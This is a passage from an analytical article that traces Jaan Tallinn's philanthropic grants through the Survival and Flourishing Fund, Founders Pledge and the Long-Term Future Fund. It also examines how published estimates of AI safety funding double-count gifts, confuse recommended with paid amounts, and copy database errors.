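Tallinn was the only funder of SFF's 2024 main round, so if Founders Pledge was paying the grants recommended in that round, the money was very probably his. The two 2023 gifts that are on his list but not on SFF's also suggest that Founders Pledge was distributing his money. Neither Tallinn nor Founders Pledge seems to have stated publicly that he makes these grants through Founders Pledge.

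SFF names Founders Pledge as the receiving charity for Tallinn's grants to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation, including $1,083,000 in 2024. This shows that Founders Pledge was meant to receive some of his money, but only for that grantee.

Yang's *10 of Founders Pledge's biggest grants* describes many of the charity's large grants as ones donors make on its advice, usually through its infrastructure. Grants recommended by SFF would use the same service slightly differently. Founders Pledge's list of grantees, *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, can't settle the question because it is incomplete, partly for confidentiality.

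Founders Pledge's income was large enough to include Tallinn's money. It received $34.5M in contributions in 2023, of which about $6.7M came from grants that Grantable found in other US organisations' returns. That leaves roughly $28M from individuals and other sources. This is more than twice the $12M or so of 2023 grants that closely match Tallinn's list or SFF's.

The largest of those grants to Founders Pledge in 2023 was $3,596,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also holds SFF's donor-advised fund. The foundation's return does not show whether the money came from that fund, because the foundation manages accounts for many donors and does not list which account funded each grant.

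The Schedule B attachments for the years through 2023 are the best place to look for stronger evidence. Founders Pledge filed as a private foundation in those years, so the public copies should name its large contributors and give descriptions and values for gifts of property, such as cryptocurrency or shares. Tallinn's name would confirm that he gave to Founders Pledge, but if he gave through an intermediary, the schedules would name the intermediary instead. Founders Pledge switched to Form 990 for 2024, so the public copy for that year does not have to include contributors' names.

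That change came in the year contributions rose from $34.5M to $142.8M. There is no evidence that Tallinn was responsible for the increase, though Grantable mentions an undated $50M gift to Founders Pledge's climate fund that could explain part of it. The $142.8M and Tallinn's five-year total of $143.4M measure different things, although the amounts are close. Founders Pledge still held $116.2M in net assets at the end of 2024, up from $6.7M a year earlier. Even if some of that money came from Tallinn, it would not yet count as endpoint grants.

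### Recipients' own disclosures

A recipient can provide better evidence than a tax return by naming its donor. *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, states that the fund had received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. SFF recommended the same amount in the first half of 2021, and the report confirms that the money arrived.

The report doesn't show where Tallinn's money went next, because the fund pools donations and makes its own grants. It lists $982,469 in grants to 18 recipients, including $177,000 to help set up the Centre for the Governance of AI as an independent nonprofit. Nobody can say how much of that grant was his. SFF also recommended $844,000 from Tallinn for the Centre that year, so his money may have reached it by two routes.

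### Payments that US returns miss

Foreign organisations, companies and individuals don't file Form 990, and they received a large part of Tallinn's 2024 grants.

| Tallinn's 2024 grants in SFF's list | Amount |
|---|---|
| Mila, a research institute in Canada | $4,000,000 |
| Companies in the FlexHEGs round | $2,699,000 |
| HitRecord AI Safety Project, a company | $1,200,000 |
| Saturn Data, a chip project | $500,000 |
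| Rootclaim, through the company Dardalin | $400,000 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer | $200,000 |
| Haydn Belfield, a researcher | $16,000 |
| Total | $9,015,000 |

These grants are 23% of the $39.2M under his name for that year. The full share is higher, because the main round also included grants to foreign universities, such as $480,000 to the Australian National University. Foreign records can sometimes help, as Faculty's accounts did with Tallinn's cryptocurrency gifts in Britain.

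Readers cannot check the Initiative Committee's $16.6M against the payer's tax return, because those grants go through SFC, a company that files no Form 990. When the recipient is a US charity, such as the Signal Foundation, its own return can show only that its total income was large enough to include the grant. For a large university, even that check is useless, because total income far exceeds a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars.

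Founders Pledge's foreign grants also became harder to trace in 2024. Founders Pledge reports them on a separate schedule of Form 990, which normally gives the region but not the recipient's name. Grantable lists 102 grants worth $26.3M for that year but total giving of $30.1M. Foreign grants probably explain much of the difference and may include the money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

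More recent payments will take time to appear in tax returns. Founders Pledge filed its 2024 return on November 3, 2025, according to GrantWatch's *Founders Pledge INC*. At that pace, a charity that paid a matching pledge in spring 2026 would not report it until late 2027.

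## How analyses of AI safety funding use the figures

Outside analysts generally take their figures for Tallinn's giving from SFF's recommendations, not from his yearly overviews. Their figures therefore leave out what he gives elsewhere, such as the $2.8M for the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2023.

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) estimates funding for research on the risks of advanced AI, mostly by adding up the grants in the main funders' databases. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations in SFF's 2025 round by the work they do. Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, part of a machine-compiled database, compares SFF with other large donors.

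| Analysis | Period | Figure for SFF | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2022 | $7M | AI safety only |
| McAleese | First round of 2023 | $13M | AI safety only |
| McAleese | 2019 to mid-2023 | $30M | AI safety only |
| *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* | 2025 | $34.2M, with $29.4M for AI | All causes |
| Longterm Wiki | One year | About $35M, with $30M for AI | All causes |
| Longterm Wiki | Since 2019 | $141M | All causes |

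For 2022, McAleese's overview gives $7M, SFF's list gives $18.2M under Tallinn's name, and Tallinn's own account gives $23M. The differences come from whose money is counted, whether the figure covers recommendations or payments, and which causes are included, not from mistakes.

### Tallinn or SFF as the funder

McAleese describes SFF as "mainly funded by Jaan Tallinn". *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide to grantmakers, omits the "mainly". Before 2026, attributing all of SFF's funding to Tallinn made little difference to the totals. In 2023, for example, SFF's list shows $31.2M from all funders, including $29.7M from Tallinn. Using SFF's total as a measure of all his giving that year causes a larger error, an underestimate, because he reported $43.2M of grants in all.

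Crediting all of SFF's grants to Tallinn is inaccurate for 2026, because Moskovitz provides more of the committed money than Tallinn does. Less Death, a longevity charity, has a 2026 recommendation of $753,000, of which $740,000 comes from Moskovitz. A database that credited this whole grant to Tallinn would overstate his part more than fiftyfold.

The donor name used for a grant can also determine whether the grant appears at all. The *Donations List Website*, Vipul Naik's database of philanthropic gifts, has a view for individual donors that leaves out private foundations and other groups. That view would include a grant entered under Tallinn's name but not the same grant entered under SFF's.

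### Recommended or paid

McAleese writes that SFF "spent" its money, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses "allocated", and Longterm Wiki uses "distributed", but all three describe recommendations.

McAleese's $13M estimate of the round's AI safety spending may be too high. His examples of what the round funded include ARC Evals, FAR AI and Redwood Research. SFF recommended a total of $7.44M for these three, but Founders Pledge paid them about $3.6M in 2023. If they never received the other $3.8M, the round's AI safety spending was closer to $9M.

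The 2025 figure has a different problem, because it includes conditional matching pledges, which affect the total much more than AI's share of it. The pledges in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that round add up to $9.39M, slightly less than the $9.71M SFF reported as conditional. Without the listed pledges, the total falls from $34.2M to $24.8M. Even if every pledge went to an AI organisation, AI would make up about 80% of the unconditional money, compared with 86% of the full total.

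Some grantmakers publish both the amount they recommended and the amount they paid out, so an analyst can choose which to use. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $13.0M between January 2022 and April 2023 and paid out $12.16M, a gap of about 6%. SFF's list gives only recommended amounts.

### All causes or only AI

SFF supports much more than AI safety. Its list has four grants from Tallinn, worth $832,000 in total between 2021 and 2024, to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules. In 2025 SFF recommended $220,000 for a project at Less Death. Other recipients include a Harvard team working on meiosis ($700,000), Pronatalist.org ($482,000), the Center for Election Science ($437,000 in one round) and the Cave Exploration Society ($20,000).

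Dividing the AI estimates by the matching totals gives a steep rise:

| SFF rounds | AI | All causes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7M | $18.2M | 38% |
| First round of 2023 | $13M | $20.1M | 65% |
| 2025 | $29.4M | $34.2M | 86% |

Some of this rise comes from changing definitions. McAleese counted research aimed at risks from advanced AI and left out topics such as fairness, privacy and disinformation. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses a looser test, whether an organisation has worked on AI in the past two years. Its author assigned each organisation one or two causes. Counting only organisations that clearly do mostly AI work gave a minimum of $28.2M. Including the full amount given to every organisation that does some AI work gave a maximum of $30.6M. The $29.4M figure is the average of the two, so the share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%. The author admitted not being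 an expert on most recipients, but expected corrections to change any category by only a few percent.

In the 2022 rows, the AI safety total depends on how the term is defined. The ten recipients most clearly working on AI safety, led by the Alignment Research Center and Redwood, add up to $6.2M, close to McAleese's $7M. Four others are harder to classify: Lightcone, the Topos Institute, Nonlinear and the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience. Including them brings the total to $9.3M, or 51% of the year's recommendations. That is still far below 86%, so the shift towards AI is probably real, though smaller than the table suggests.

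These shares cover SFF's recommendations, not all of Tallinn's giving. Nobody seems to have sorted his full itemised lists by cause. Two of his largest gifts outside SFF's list in 2023 were for AI, one to the Cooperative AI Foundation and one to a cooperative AI lab at Carnegie Mellon, so AI's share of his total giving need not be lower.

### Counting the same gift twice

Estimates of the whole field add up grants from many grantmakers, some of which fund each other. A total that includes both Tallinn's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund and the fund's own grants counts the same money twice.

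McAleese corrected for the largest overlap by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from Open Philanthropy's total. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz, supplied about half of the fund's money. He noted that SFF had also given the fund significant amounts, but he described no similar correction for SFF. This made no difference in 2022, because SFF's list has no grant to the fund that year. It would matter more for 2021, when $2.79M (15%) of Tallinn's $18.4M in recommendations went to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund.

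A later project, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), tracks funding across all the causes of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Its author found that an earlier version had dropped every grant by the charity evaluator GiveWell that listed Open Philanthropy as a donor. This correction removes too much when several donors share a grant. The same mistake with Tallinn would delete all of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants because he supplied some of the money.

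The author first concluded that effective altruist funding had fallen steadily since 2022. Readers pointed out missing sources, including Founders Pledge, and the author withdrew the conclusion after adding more data. The added data improved coverage, but including Founders Pledge creates another overlap because it very probably pays many of Tallinn's SFF grants. The sum below shows the result of adding all three organisations' 2023 figures in full.

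| 2023, all causes | Amount |
|---|---|
| SFF's list, all funders | $31.24M |
| Long-Term Future Fund's grants | $6.67M |
| Founders Pledge's grants | $33.03M |
| Simple sum | $70.94M |
| Less SFF's recommended gift to the Long-Term Future Fund | −$0.69M |
| Less Founders Pledge payments that overlap with SFF's list | −$8.77M |
| Corrected sum | $61.48M |

The simple sum counts the $692,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund three times: as a recommendation in SFF's list, as part of a Founders Pledge payment to the Centre for Effective Altruism's US charity, and as grants by the fund itself. If the total includes only SFF and the fund, removing the double count lowers it slightly, from $37.91M to $37.22M. Adding Founders Pledge makes the correction much larger, and the simple sum is then 15% too high.

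The $8.77M includes only the clearest overlaps between the tax return and SFF's 2023 rows. Adding the payments to Redwood and FAR AI would bring it to about $10.5M. Timing could shift some of the money between years, though probably not by much for the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund was spending about $1M a month in spring 2023 and had about $1M in reserve in early July.

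Adding Lightspeed's $9.62M to SFF's cumulative list counts $2.0M twice, because the list already includes some second Lightspeed payments. If the $29.0M that SFF recommended to Moskovitz in 2026 also appears in the records of the grantmaker he funds, adding those records to SFF's list would produce a far larger error than any of the other overlaps.

### Errors copied into databases

Longterm Wiki copies many of its grant records from SFF, including the mistakes. The wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists Orthogonal at $55K, the same figure as SFF's list, although Orthogonal was due $713,000. Readers who check SFF's list against the wiki may therefore mistake a copied figure for independent confirmation.

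The same page records the AI Futures Project's 2025 grant as $2M, which its notes break down into a firm $1,535,000 and a conditional $500,000. Conditional money is harder to spot in the summary table further down, which lists $300K for the Flourishing Future Foundation with no note, although only $30,000 of that was firm.

The wiki dates grants from the second half of 2022 to July 2022 and those from the first half of 2023 to January 2023, apparently by using the first month of each half-year. These are not payment dates. ALLFED's grant from the second half of 2022, for instance, seems to have arrived in 2023.

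Longterm Wiki checks some of its own claims, with mixed results. Its *Survival and Flourishing Fund* page lists the 2025 round as "Revenue: $34.3 million" and marks the claim "unverifiable". The check failed because it used an excerpt without totals; SFF's full announcement gives the figure. The more serious error is calling the money revenue, since SFF's donors pay the recipients directly.

The $141M total in *Longtermist Funders* seems to leave out the 2025 pledges, although the wiki entry's $34.33M for 2025 includes them. SFF's rows for 2019 to 2025 add up to about $151M with the pledges and $141.6M without them. The entry also gives the AI share as 86%, without the range or caveats in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. It puts Tallinn's fortune at about $900M, the figure McAleese used in 2023, but Tallinn's Anthropic shares have since made him a billionaire.

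### When the errors matter

Most of these errors are too small to affect an estimate of the field to the nearest tens of millions of dollars. McAleese's overview estimated that four AI companies contributed $32M a year to safety work, with a range of $19M to $54M, and put academic funding between $220,000 and $64M. Changing Orthogonal's figure from $55,000 to $713,000 would be negligible next to that uncertainty, as would correcting the double-counted gift to the Long-Term Future Fund. The errors involving Founders Pledge and the 2025 pledges, at around $9M each, are closer to the size that would affect such an estimate. Treating all of SFF's 2026 recommendations as Tallinn's creates an error well above that size.

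Rankings of funders are less robust, except at the top. McAleese's 2022 figures are $73M for Open Philanthropy, $32M for the FTX Future Fund, $7M for SFF and $5M for the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund would still rank first and second if the $7M were replaced with all $23M that Tallinn reported. But SFF leads the Long-Term Future Fund by only $2M, and the classification of $3M in SFF grants is debatable, so a slightly stricter definition of AI safety could close most of the gap.

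Rankings of recipients change more when matching pledges are left out. With the pledges included, the AI Futures Project was the largest recipient in SFF's 2025 round, at $2,035,000, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was third, at $1,607,000. Without them, the AI Policy Institute ranks first, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has no firm recommendation. Anyone tracing Tallinn's support for one of these groups would need to find out how much of the pledged money it received.
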